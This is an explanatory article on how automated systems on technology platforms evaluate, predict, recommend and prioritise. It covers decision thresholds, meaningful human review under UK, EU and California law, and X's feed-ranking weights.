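# Automated systems that replace human judgement: evaluation, prediction, recommendation and prioritisation on technology platforms

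## What does it mean for software to decide instead of a person?

Technology platforms, and firms that buy software from outside vendors, use automated systems to score people, predict their behaviour, choose what they see and order the queues they wait in. Some of these systems advise an employee, who then decides. Others remove a post, decline a card payment or reject a job application before any employee has looked at it. An *automated decision* is an outcome for a person or an item that software determines and that takes effect. *Decision support* is software output that a person weighs with other information before deciding. The software may follow if-then rules that a programmer wrote, or use machine learning, which derives its rules from a large set of past examples.

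*Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* treats a decision as automated only if an algorithm makes the final choice. An algorithm that helps with a decision, or carries it out afterwards, does not meet this test. Payroll software that pays a bonus after a manager has approved it therefore makes no decision, even if the payment takes very little human effort.

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, and the caption condemned the attack. Automated systems at Meta, which owns Instagram, removed the video under the company's rule on violent and graphic content. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal because Meta's classifiers (programs that estimate how likely an item is to belong to a category,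 here "breaks the rule") gave a high-confidence result. No human reviewed the post at either stage, according to the December 2023 *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions and whose rulings bind the company. After the Board selected the case, Meta looked at the post again and could not tell whether the video showed visible internal organs, which the rule forbids. Meta concluded that the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen even if the organs were visible, because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

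### Evaluation, prediction, recommendation and prioritisation

Scoring that video against a rule is *evaluation*, which assesses what something is now. *Prediction* estimates what will happen. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the lender Upstart, which uses machine learning to predict whether a loan applicant will be able to repay. *Recommendation* chooses what to show someone, as Instagram does when it suggests posts. *Prioritisation* ranks cases that compete for something scarce. Many American cities have used the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that assesses how vulnerable a homeless person is, to work out who should get housing help first.

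One function can use the output of another. Instagram's recommendations use predictions of what each user will find interesting. Some healthcare systems prioritise patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment will cost, because billing records are easy to obtain and cost is assumed to reflect need. A decision can also matter without being a refusal. When Meta restored the Al-Shifa video, it excluded the video from recommendations to adults. The Board objected to this too, arguing that it reduced the reach of material of very high public interest.

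### The parts of a decision

Most automated decisions consist of data, a score, a threshold, an action and an appeal. Liu and colleagues write the middle steps as a rule in which the software acts if $R(X) > t$. Here $X$ is the information about a case, $R(X)$ is the score, usually an estimated probability, and $t$ is the threshold at which the software switches from one action to another.

People work on the data long before the software handles any particular case. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that a spam filter learns from messages people have labelled as spam or not spam. People also have to define what the software should look for, which is easy for spam but much harder for "a good employee". A company that defines good as "rarely late" will mark down people who live far from work, however well they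 do the job. A person can also collect the data for an individual case. For the VI-SPDAT, a caseworker has an hour-long conversation with a client, much of it about things the client may find painful to discuss.

Software nearly always produces the score, but either the software or a person may act on it. A spam filter moves a message on its own, while a bank employee may read a computer's credit assessment and then decide about the loan. Other systems decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person, which *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR* classes as partial automation. The range of uncertain scores sent to a person is called the *review band*.

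The last stage, the appeal, can also be automated, though people tend to imagine that a human handles it. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that users who had wrongly lost Facebook and Instagram accounts could often appeal only through more AI. When a person does review appeals, but nothing else, they see only the cases that somebody contests.

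### Where the threshold comes from

Someone has to choose $t$, based either on a budget (a programme with forty flats takes the forty highest scores) or on how serious each of the software's two possible mistakes would be. A *false positive* is action against a case that the software should have left alone, such as the removal of the Al-Shifa video. A *false negative* is a failure to act on a case that called for action.

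Let $p$ be the probability that a case does call for action, and let $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ be the costs of a false positive and a false negative, with correct decisions costing nothing. If the software acts, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. If it does nothing, the expected cost is $p\,c_{FN}$. Acting is the cheaper option when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

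Suppose a platform judges that wrongly removing a post does 9 units of harm and wrongly leaving one up does 1. If each post's score is the estimated probability that it should be removed, the threshold for removal is 9/(9+1), or 0.9. A post with a score of 0.85 stays up, because removing it has an expected harm of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and leaving it up has an expected harm of only 0.85. A post with a score of 0.95 comes down, because the expected harm is 0.45 from removing it and 0.95 from leaving it up. If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If the harms are swapped, it falls to 0.1, and the software will remove many posts that are probably fine.

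That last result is correct, though it looks like a mistake. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) pointed out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his illustration, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole sum, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. By the same reasoning, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 3.8%, but a $10 payment only above about 40%. At a score of 4%, 96 of every 100 customers whom the bank refuses a $1,000 payment are honest. The $20 cost of refusing them is the bank's estimate of its own loss from annoying a customer. The calculation includes the harm to a customer stranded abroad with a declined card only if the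 bank adds it.

*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that thresholding a score with this formula is the best strategy if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, nine in ten of the cases that score 0.9 call for action. Many scores are not calibrated. Elkan noted that naive Bayesian classifiers, which are simple and long established, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 even when they rank the cases in the right order. The usual remedy, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes, is to try many thresholds on past cases with known answers and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

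### Counting the errors

Two ratios describe how a system performs at a given threshold. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that needed a flag. *Recall* is the share of cases needing a flag that the system flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and it usually lowers precision because the extra flagged cases are more doubtful.

A system can have both poor recall and poor precision. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. In that evaluation, the system missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, a recall of 33%, and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Its precision depends on how common sepsis is. If 100 in 1,000 patients had it, the system would raise 180 alerts, of which 33 would be correct, a precision of about 18%.

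Companies sometimes publish a system's recall without its precision. TikTok claims that it removes 99.3% of violating content, according to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026). That figure measures recall, and a system that deleted every video would score 100%. It doesn't measure precision, the share of removed content that actually broke the rules. Automated systems flagged a video by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, for "violent and criminal behaviour". In the video, a fact-checker gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed it and rejected the appeal, but reinstated it after Full Fact wrote publicly about the removal, which TikTok then called a moderation error.

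### Setting the rule and judging the case

The Al-Shifa removal involved a lot of human judgement. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, amid a surge of violent material on its platforms, Meta lowered the confidence thresholds at which its classifiers removed graphic content originating in Israel and Gaza. This made the classifiers less likely to miss violating posts but more likely to remove legitimate ones. Meta made this trade-off in the name of safety. It also anticipated some of the damage. Software automatically removes posts that match a video on a banned list, and Meta withheld the "strikes" that normally follow so that people would not lose their accounts over these removals. By 11 December it had still not restored the thresholds.

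All of that is *rule-setting*, a decision about cases in bulk. *Case judgement* is a person's consideration of one individual case, and the video got none until the Board stepped in. The threshold formula shows the difference. People choose the data, how bad each kind of error is, and the threshold. The formula then gives an answer for every future post without anyone having to look at the post. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 is a serious moral choice about posts in general, because by the same formula it means treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss instead of nine times.

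When software decides, people have still made earlier decisions, and they remain responsible for the result. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that when an AI system takes decisions, some organisation decided to use it for that task, though he adds that the organisation has often bought a product in which someone else had already made many of the important choices. But people who set a rule in advance can provide only for what they think of at the time. The Al-Shifa video was allowed on a second look because of its purpose, which was plain from the caption but could not change the automated decision. The Board found that Meta's systems did not appear to be set up to put a warning screen on graphic videos posted to condemn violence, and that it was unclear whether the classifiers could have passed such a post to a human reviewer.

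Some systems blur the distinction between human and automated decisions. Meta keeps banks of videos that its staff have already assessed, and software removes any new upload that matches one. The software applies the earlier human judgement to each match, but that judgement may not be right for every upload, since people can post the same footage with captions celebrating an attack or mourning it.

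### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers were grading the division of labour between people and machines well before social media. The best-known scheme comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It uses a ten-step scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) lists all ten steps, which in paraphrase run:

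1. The person does everything unaided.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
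10. It acts alone and leaves the person out altogether.

At level 5, the system acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects, and from level 7 the person learns of the decision afterwards or not at all. This person is the operator, someone on the company's side, so telling an Instagram user that their post has been removed does not move the system down the scale.

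Parasuraman and colleagues then split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each stage gets its own level, so one system can be fully automated at some stages and fully manual at others. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes REsCUE, a tool for executive coaches that its designers place at level 10 for acquiring and analysing information and level 1 for the other two stages. It picks out cues from the session automatically, and the coach works out what they mean and whether to ask another question. The VI-SPDAT is manual at the first stage, where a caseworker gathers every answer, while the Al-Shifa removal was automatic from start to finish.

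Even when a person makes the decision, software can determine what information they see. *Algorithms in the court* applies the stages to judges. At the low end of information acquisition, the computer gathers material, displays it and offers ways to filter it. At the full end, it filters and prioritises without displaying anything. A judge could then make every ruling personally and never see what the software had left out.

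*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because its single dimension implies that more automation must mean less human control, when good design can aim for high levels of both. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The scale is also hard to apply to platforms because it describes an operator facing a decision. It has no level for an employee who changes the outcome for a very large number of posts by moving a threshold, without opening any of them.

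### Why firms automate

The most obvious reason to let software decide is volume. Meta lowered its thresholds during a surge of violent posts, partly to catch material where it had few human reviewers available. Another reason is speed. A card payment has to be approved or declined while the customer waits at the till, which leaves no time for a person to review it.

Cost is harder to separate from claims about quality. Full Fact cites reports that TikTok has cut hundreds of British trust and safety jobs over the past two years. According to *Meta čelí kritice* (2026), Dotekomanie's Czech report on the account bans, Meta announced this year that AI would take over more of its moderation and appeals, and shortly afterwards laid off thousands of employees, including people who had handled such cases. A Meta spokesman said that the new systems make 13% fewer wrong decisions than human moderators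 and find 10% more violations. These are the company's own figures, and because they are relative, they don't show how many wrong decisions remain.

Consistency can matter even when software saves no labour. American cities adopted the VI-SPDAT, a tool for assessing homeless people through an hour-long interview, largely because the federal housing department required them in 2013 to standardise their assessments. The alternatives were to rely on order of arrival, luck or the discretion of whichever caseworker a person got. Evaluations later found that the tool could miss how vulnerable particular people were and that some groups fared worse under it. Its developer announced that cities should phase it out.

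## Where does assistance end and replacement begin?

At level 5 of the ten-step scale, software acts only if a person approves. A recruiter who reads an application and then agrees with the software that it is weak has given that approval. So has a recruiter who clicks "reject" four hundred times in an afternoon because the software coloured four hundred candidates red, without considering any of their applications.

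Regulators have to tell these two recruiters apart because a firm usually owes a person more, such as notice or a chance to contest the result, when software rather than staff makes an important decision about them. Lawyers call a decision *solely automated* if it had no *meaningful human involvement*. Involvement is meaningful if the reviewer understands the software's output, considers the case and has authority to change the result before it applies. Firms have an incentive to believe that their own reviewers meet this standard, since they usually owe less if they do.

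### Red, amber and green candidates

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Many of these tools give each candidate a "fit score" based on written applications, skills tests and the weight the recruiter gives to qualities such as adaptability. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers thought they were using decision support, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and picked the candidates who went through. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that in practice they were making solely automated decisions.

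An ICO case study shows how assistance becomes replacement. A tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores but, with many applications to get through, concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

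So the same tool can assist a manager's judgement of one candidate and replace it for the next. The manager weighs up a green candidate's score, profile and answers. An amber candidate gets the same consideration only if the manager happens to open their file, and the candidate cannot tell whether that happened.

The manager's attention is also in the wrong place to catch strong candidates whom the tool wrongly marks red, because only someone who reads the red applications can spot that mistake. A weak candidate wrongly marked green will probably be identified at interview anyway.

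For contrast, the ICO describes a recruiter who uses a tool that ranks candidates on their interview answers. The recruiter reviews every score and profile, reads the answers, can consult other material such as CVs, and then decides about each person. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement and doesn't require the recruiter to disagree with the ranking.

Some employers could point to the hiring managers and psychologists who often help to configure the tool's scoring. The ICO does not accept this as involvement in the decision, because design happens long before anyone applies and can't alter a particular outcome. In the terms used earlier, those people are setting the rule, however carefully, and not exercising case judgement.

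### The British and European rules

The UK's test is whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". Parliament introduced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, the country's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The ICO interprets the phrase to mean that a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. On a platform, a moderator's review on appeal, however careful, doesn't make an automated removal a human decision, because the post has already been removed.

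Article 22A applies only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The ICO gives more detailed advice in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a consultation draft published on 31 March. The ICO plans to withdraw the previous version only once the new one is final.

The 2025 Act also changed the consequences of a decision counting as solely automated. Britain used to prohibit solely automated significant decisions except under specific conditions. Organisations now have more freedom to take such decisions if they put safeguards in place, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. An employer whose red-amber-green system rejects candidates without proper human review can therefore fix the problem in two ways. It can make sure that someone properly considers every candidate, or it can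 accept that software is rejecting people and give those people the safeguards. It must do one or the other even if a manager was present.

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would let firms rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. This would change when firms may automate decisions, but the proposal kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing" and did not settle the older question of what counts as automation.

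The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made any decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because only the lender would have to give one and it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

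The ruling matters for any platform or employer that buys scores from an outside vendor. The Court looked at how much the score counted, whereas the ICO, in its recruitment example, looked at what the manager did with each application. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. A loan officer who read an entire file attentively would be meaningfully involved, but could still rely strongly on the score by giving it most of the weight. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, since it came after the UK left the EU.

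### How California narrowed its test

California tried both approaches in less than two years. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) announced its first draft rules on 27 November 2023 in *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023). A legal commentary on JD Supra (2023), a site that carries law firms' analysis, noted that the draft defined automated decision-making technology broadly, covering software that made or executed a decision as well as software that only helped to "facilitate human decisionmaking". By March 2024 the CPPA had changed "facilitate" to "substantially facilitate", according to Orrick's *CPPA releases latest draft of automated decision-making technology regulation* (2024).

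In November 2024, the CPPA's formal *Proposed Text* (2024) defined "substantially": software substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as a key factor, for example if a reviewer treated a score as a primary factor in a significant decision about someone. The proposed rules covered a business that uses a spreadsheet to analyse personal information about its best managers, looks for the traits they share among junior staff, and uses the matches to identify whom it will promote. They did not cover a manager who enters colleagues' ratings of each junior employee into a spreadsheet, which adds them up, and then uses the totals to decide on promotions, because people had already evaluated each employee and the spreadsheet merely organised their evaluations.

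The CPPA abandoned "facilitate" in May 2025. The final text, the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), covers technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it. That second phrase sounds like a matter of degree, but the definition makes it a yes-or-no question: a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

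- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
- have authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The manager in the ICO's case study would probably pass on the first and last points, because they know what red means and are free to ignore it, but fail on the middle one, because they have not analysed anything.

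The table applies the successive tests to four ways of rejecting a job candidate. The answers are interpretations of the wording, because the people who wrote the rules did not work through these cases.

| What happens to the candidate | California, 2023 draft | California, 2024 proposal | California, final rule | UK Article 22A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects the candidate and nobody looks | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
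| A manager glances at a red score and clicks | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| A manager reads everything but gives the score most weight | Applies | Applies | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| A manager reads everything and the score plays a small part | Probably applies | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The third row shows what California gave up and where the SCHUFA ruling could make a difference in the EU, if an outside firm supplied the score. A wider test is still possible in California. Another state law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Government Code section 11546.45.5*, defines automated decision systems to include those that "assist or replace" human discretion, with exceptions for tools such as spam filters and calculators.

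The final privacy rules are narrow in a second way, because the main duties apply only when a business uses the technology for a "significant decision", meaning one about lending or other financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list and made clear that advertising is not on it. Removing an ordinary user's post isn't on the list either, so the rules would not cover the Al-Shifa removal, even though no person was involved in it.

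### Why "facilitate" went, and what critics feared

The CPPA said it made the change to concentrate for now on the riskier uses, those without human involvement, to make the rules simpler for businesses to apply, and to bring them closer to privacy law elsewhere. It added that it might revisit the definition. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* also describes the final version as closer to the EU and British focus on fully automated decisions.

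In a submission that the CPPA published, one commenter argued that "automated decisionmaking" is a term of art from European law for decisions based solely on automated processing, so a rule about assisting tools would conflict with the California statute. The agency never accepted this. When another commenter argued that even "substantially replace" went too far, the agency answered that the legislation did not limit it to solely automated decisions. The narrowing was therefore a policy choice, at least on the agency's own view of its powers.

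The agency made that choice under pressure from business groups, state lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom, who had all objected to earlier drafts, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site. LAist also reported the staff's estimate that the changes would cut businesses' first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million. Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) attributes the reduction partly to the narrower scope of automated decision-making and partly to lighter cybersecurity audits. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Jennifer Urban, a member of the agency's board, told colleagues "We've really cut to the bone" and said the revised draft had moved further from consumer protection and towards business than the board had asked.

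Worker and consumer advocates thought the new test would be easy to escape. Swati Chintala of the advocacy group TechEquity warned in Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025) that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage" by claiming that its system did not substantially replace human decisions. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises and answers public comments, includes other objections. Some commenters feared that "even glancing involvement" by a person would be enough to avoid the rules, and said that businesses had already used this strategy to avoid New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144. Others pointed to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough, and asked for a rule that reviewers must have sufficient time and resources as well as authority.

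The CPPA replied that a business can't avoid the rule through self-certification, because if it uses the technology without human involvement, it is breaking the law whatever it claims. It also said that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources. If the agency holds businesses to that, a three-second glance will not be enough. But it declined to write the time and resources requirement into the rule itself, so reviewers and their employers have to find it in a reply to a comment. The point about self-certification is legally correct but only partly answers the worry, because a business makes the first judgement about its own reviewers, and nobody outside will contradict it unless the agency investigates or someone complains.

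Businesses had the opposite complaint about the same words. Some told the CPPA that a reviewer could never get through all the "relevant" information, and proposed requiring only a reviewer equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without a duty to review each result. The agency said that reviewers don't have to look at "all" information, and kept the wording. It also refused to exempt "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates by keyword. If such a search settles a significant decision with no human involvement, the rules apply. Even without machine learning, a search for "leadership" could rule out a candidate whose CV says "people management" before anyone has seen the CV.

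Littler, a law firm that advises employers, suggests that they may want to add adequate human review to their processes so that the rules no longer apply. The ICO offers British employers the same option. This is evasion only if the review is superficial. A reviewer who really considers each person gives the candidate what the advocates wanted in the first place. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of the rules, so no actual case has yet tested how much review is enough.

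### What firms call their own systems

Official statistics on automated decisions mostly rely on firms to classify their own systems. The ICO's impact assessment cites a government survey in which 1% of British businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large firms, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems still involve humans to some extent.

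The regulator's recruitment work makes that inference doubtful. Most of those employers would have answered the survey in good faith but incorrectly. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said that they automated rejections entirely. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and most British businesses are too small to need software for sorting applicants, so there is no reason to expect the figures to match. Still, 1% is best read as the share of firms that recognise they are automating decisions.

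Questions about checking have a similar weakness. According to the ICO, 84% of British organisations that use AI say they check automated outputs, 67% report significant checking, and only 2% report no oversight. A manager who glances at every red candidate could truthfully report checking the outputs. Sources also use the term "automated decision-making" differently. The same ICO document reports Bank of England figures in which 55% of financial firms' AI applications involve automated decision-making, but only 2% of those uses are fully autonomous. The Bank was apparently using the term more loosely than the ICO, which reserves it for decisions without meaningful human involvement.

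### Signs that software has replaced the reviewer

Since labels are unreliable, it helps to look at what reviewers do. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, and its tool marks 200 green, 300 amber and 500 red. A manager spends five minutes on each green application, two minutes on each of 150 amber applications and three seconds on each red one. Nobody opens the other 150 amber applications, and the employer rejects those candidates when it fills the vacancy.

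**Coverage**, the share of cases that a person opens, is the easiest thing to check. The ICO expects meaningful involvement for every candidate, so the 150 unopened ambers alone mean that the employer has fallen short. But the software's log counts 850 of the 1,000 applications as opened, including 500 that the manager only glanced at. The manager could therefore raise coverage to 100% by opening every file, without reading any more than before.

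**Time per case** shows when a reviewer has only glanced at applications, but averaging hides this. The manager worked for just over 22 hours, an average of about 80 seconds per application, which might look respectable for a first sift, but half the candidates got three seconds. Time can mislead even when it is broken down by colour. Three seconds is enough to see that an applicant for a lorry-driving job has no licence, and a reviewer can spend five minutes on a file while reading only the software's summary of it.

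So it matters what independent information the reviewer has. A reviewer who sees only a red label has no basis for disagreeing with it. The recruiter in the ICO's good example had the candidates' answers and could consult their CVs, and California's rule requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information as well as the output. But access to that information is little evidence that the reviewer exercised judgement, because the manager in the ICO's bad example could also open every candidate's answers.

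**Authority** is a similar test. If a reviewer can't change the result, the system has replaced their judgement, but it may have done so even if they can. An employer might give a manager full power to overrule the system's red ratings, but require a written justification each time and set a target of 500 decisions a day. The manager would seldom use that power.

The **override rate**, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change, looks more promising because it records what people actually did. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of right outputs that the reviewer mistakenly changes. Then

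$$\text{override rate} = e\,d + (1-e)\,f.$$

An alert reviewer and a passive one, neither of whom ever changes a correct result, can have the same override rate if their tools differ in accuracy. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and the alert reviewer corrects 90% of its errors, the override rate is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%. If a tool is wrong in 18% of cases and the passive reviewer corrects only 10% of its errors, the rate is 0.18 × 0.1, also 1.8%. In 1,000 cases, each reviewer changes 18 results, but the alert one leaves 2 errors and the passive one leaves 162.

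A high override rate isn't reassuring either. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a bored reviewer reverses a random fifth of its results. The override rate is 20%, but the reviewer corrects only 20 of the errors and adds 180 new ones. To interpret an override rate, the employer has to know how often the tool is wrong, and it can't learn that from the overrides. It could estimate the error rate by asking someone to judge a random sample of applications without seeing the colours.

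The last sign is whether **outcomes would differ without the person**. It is more informative to ask whether the manager would have changed the result if the tool had been wrong, which is close to the ICO's question about whether a person *can* exercise real influence. Identical rejections with the manager on holiday wouldn't prove that the manager did nothing, because a conscientious manager could have read all 1,000 applications and found that the tool had got every one right. An employer can test this by putting a few strong applications in the red pile. If the manager rejects them in three seconds each, the software is deciding about the reds. If the manager rescues them, that is good evidence of attention, but only for mistakes as obvious as the planted ones. The test doesn't cover the 150 amber candidates whose applications nobody opened.

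## How does ranking decide who gets seen?

The software never marked the 150 amber candidates in that example for rejection, but they lost the job because the manager ran out of time and stopped opening files. Ranking has this effect wherever there are more items than anyone can review. If people look at only the first $k$ of $N$ items, the rest are in effect rejected, though no log records a rejection.

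Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 100 applications. The hundredth applicant's score is then the pass mark, although nobody set it. If that person scored 0.731 and the next scored 0.730, the recruiter reads one application and not the other because of a difference that is probably much smaller than the error in the scores. The pass mark also depends on who else applies. Someone who ranks 80th among 1,000 applicants would rank about 160th among 2,000 similar ones, and would go unread with the same CV and score.

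A good ranking can still leave most of the suitable applicants unread. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 applicants are suitable, and 60 of those are in the top 100, which the recruiter reads. A random 100 would contain about 10, so the ranking gives the recruiter six times as many suitable applicants for the same amount of reading. Precision, the share of the applicants read who are suitable, is 60%. But the other 140 suitable applicants are further down, so recall, the share of all suitable applicants who are read, is only 30%. The recruiter can work out the precision from the applications already read, but can't estimate the recall without reading some of the other 1,900. A random 100 of those would contain about seven suitable applicants.

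A low rank can be less final than a refusal. If none of the first 100 applicants is suitable, a recruiter may look at the next 100. A job applicant appears on only one list per vacancy, but a social media post gets many chances because the platform makes a separate list for each viewer. A post that ranks 400th for one person may rank third for another.

### How X builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code. The code produces the "For You" feed, which users see by default. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the average user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day there, so $k$ is small.

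X (2026) explains in the code's documentation that the software first gathers candidates from a store of recent posts by accounts the viewer follows and from a search through everyone else's posts. For the search, it represents the viewer and each post as an *embedding*, a list of numbers. The viewer's list partly reflects what they have liked, replied to and shared. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the code made with the help of AI, puts the combined pool at a few thousand posts. The software does not consider any other posts for this viewer.

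The software then filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen or written, and any that come from accounts they have blocked or contain words they have muted.

Next, a model adapted from Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, estimates how likely the viewer is to like, reply to, repost or report each remaining post, or to follow or mute its author, among other actions. The blogger counts about sixty predictions per post. The model assesses each post separately, so its predictions don't depend on which other posts are in the pool.

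The software combines the predictions into one number by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability of an action and $w_i$ is its weight. Welcome actions have positive weights, while mutes, blocks and reports have negative ones. X published the weights in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists some of the main ones: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 each for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

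The weight of 5 for a reply multiplies the estimated chance that *this viewer* will reply. Hutchinson makes the easy mistake of describing these weights as points per action, as if a post gained 5 points whenever somebody replied to it. The weights are −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, so the same mistake led to a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are far rarer than likes, and the predicted probability of one is usually tiny, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

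The software then multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, with the multiplier never falling below 0.25, so that one busy account doesn't fill the feed. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. It can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Without something like this, new authors could fail to find an audience, since a post that nobody sees can't attract the reactions that would show whether people like it.

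Finally, the software sorts the posts by score and selects 50. A check then removes any that are deleted, spam or too violent. The viewer gets 35, and the other 15 are spares, so that removals don't leave gaps in the feed.

Outsiders can now follow most of the arithmetic X uses to rank posts. After X released code in January, researchers complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the code wasn't enough to show how the platform works. The August release went much further, but Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X still withholds the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. X says publishing them would help people evade the rules.

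### How one weight reverses the order

Suppose two posts compete for the last place in someone's feed. One is a photo of an allotment. The model predicts a 20% chance that this viewer will like it and a 1% chance that they will reply. The other is a complaint about cyclists, with a 4% chance of each. The example leaves out all other actions to keep the sums short.

| Weight on a reply | Allotment photo | Cycling complaint | Which ranks higher |
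|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (X's weight) | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.22 | The complaint |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.12 | 0.5 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.10 | The photo |

The posts, the viewer and the predictions are the same in both rows. The order flips when the reply weight passes about 2.7. If there is also a 1 in 2,000 chance that the viewer will report the complaint, its score at X's weights drops by 234 × 0.0005, or about 0.12, and the photo ranks first again.

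X's staff choose the weights, which set how much each predicted action, such as a reply, counts towards a post's ranking. The company says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, meaning that the model learns what makes a post relevant to someone. That claim is about the predictions, such as how likely someone is to reply, which a model can learn from past behaviour. Staff still have to decide how much a reply should count, because past behaviour can't determine that.

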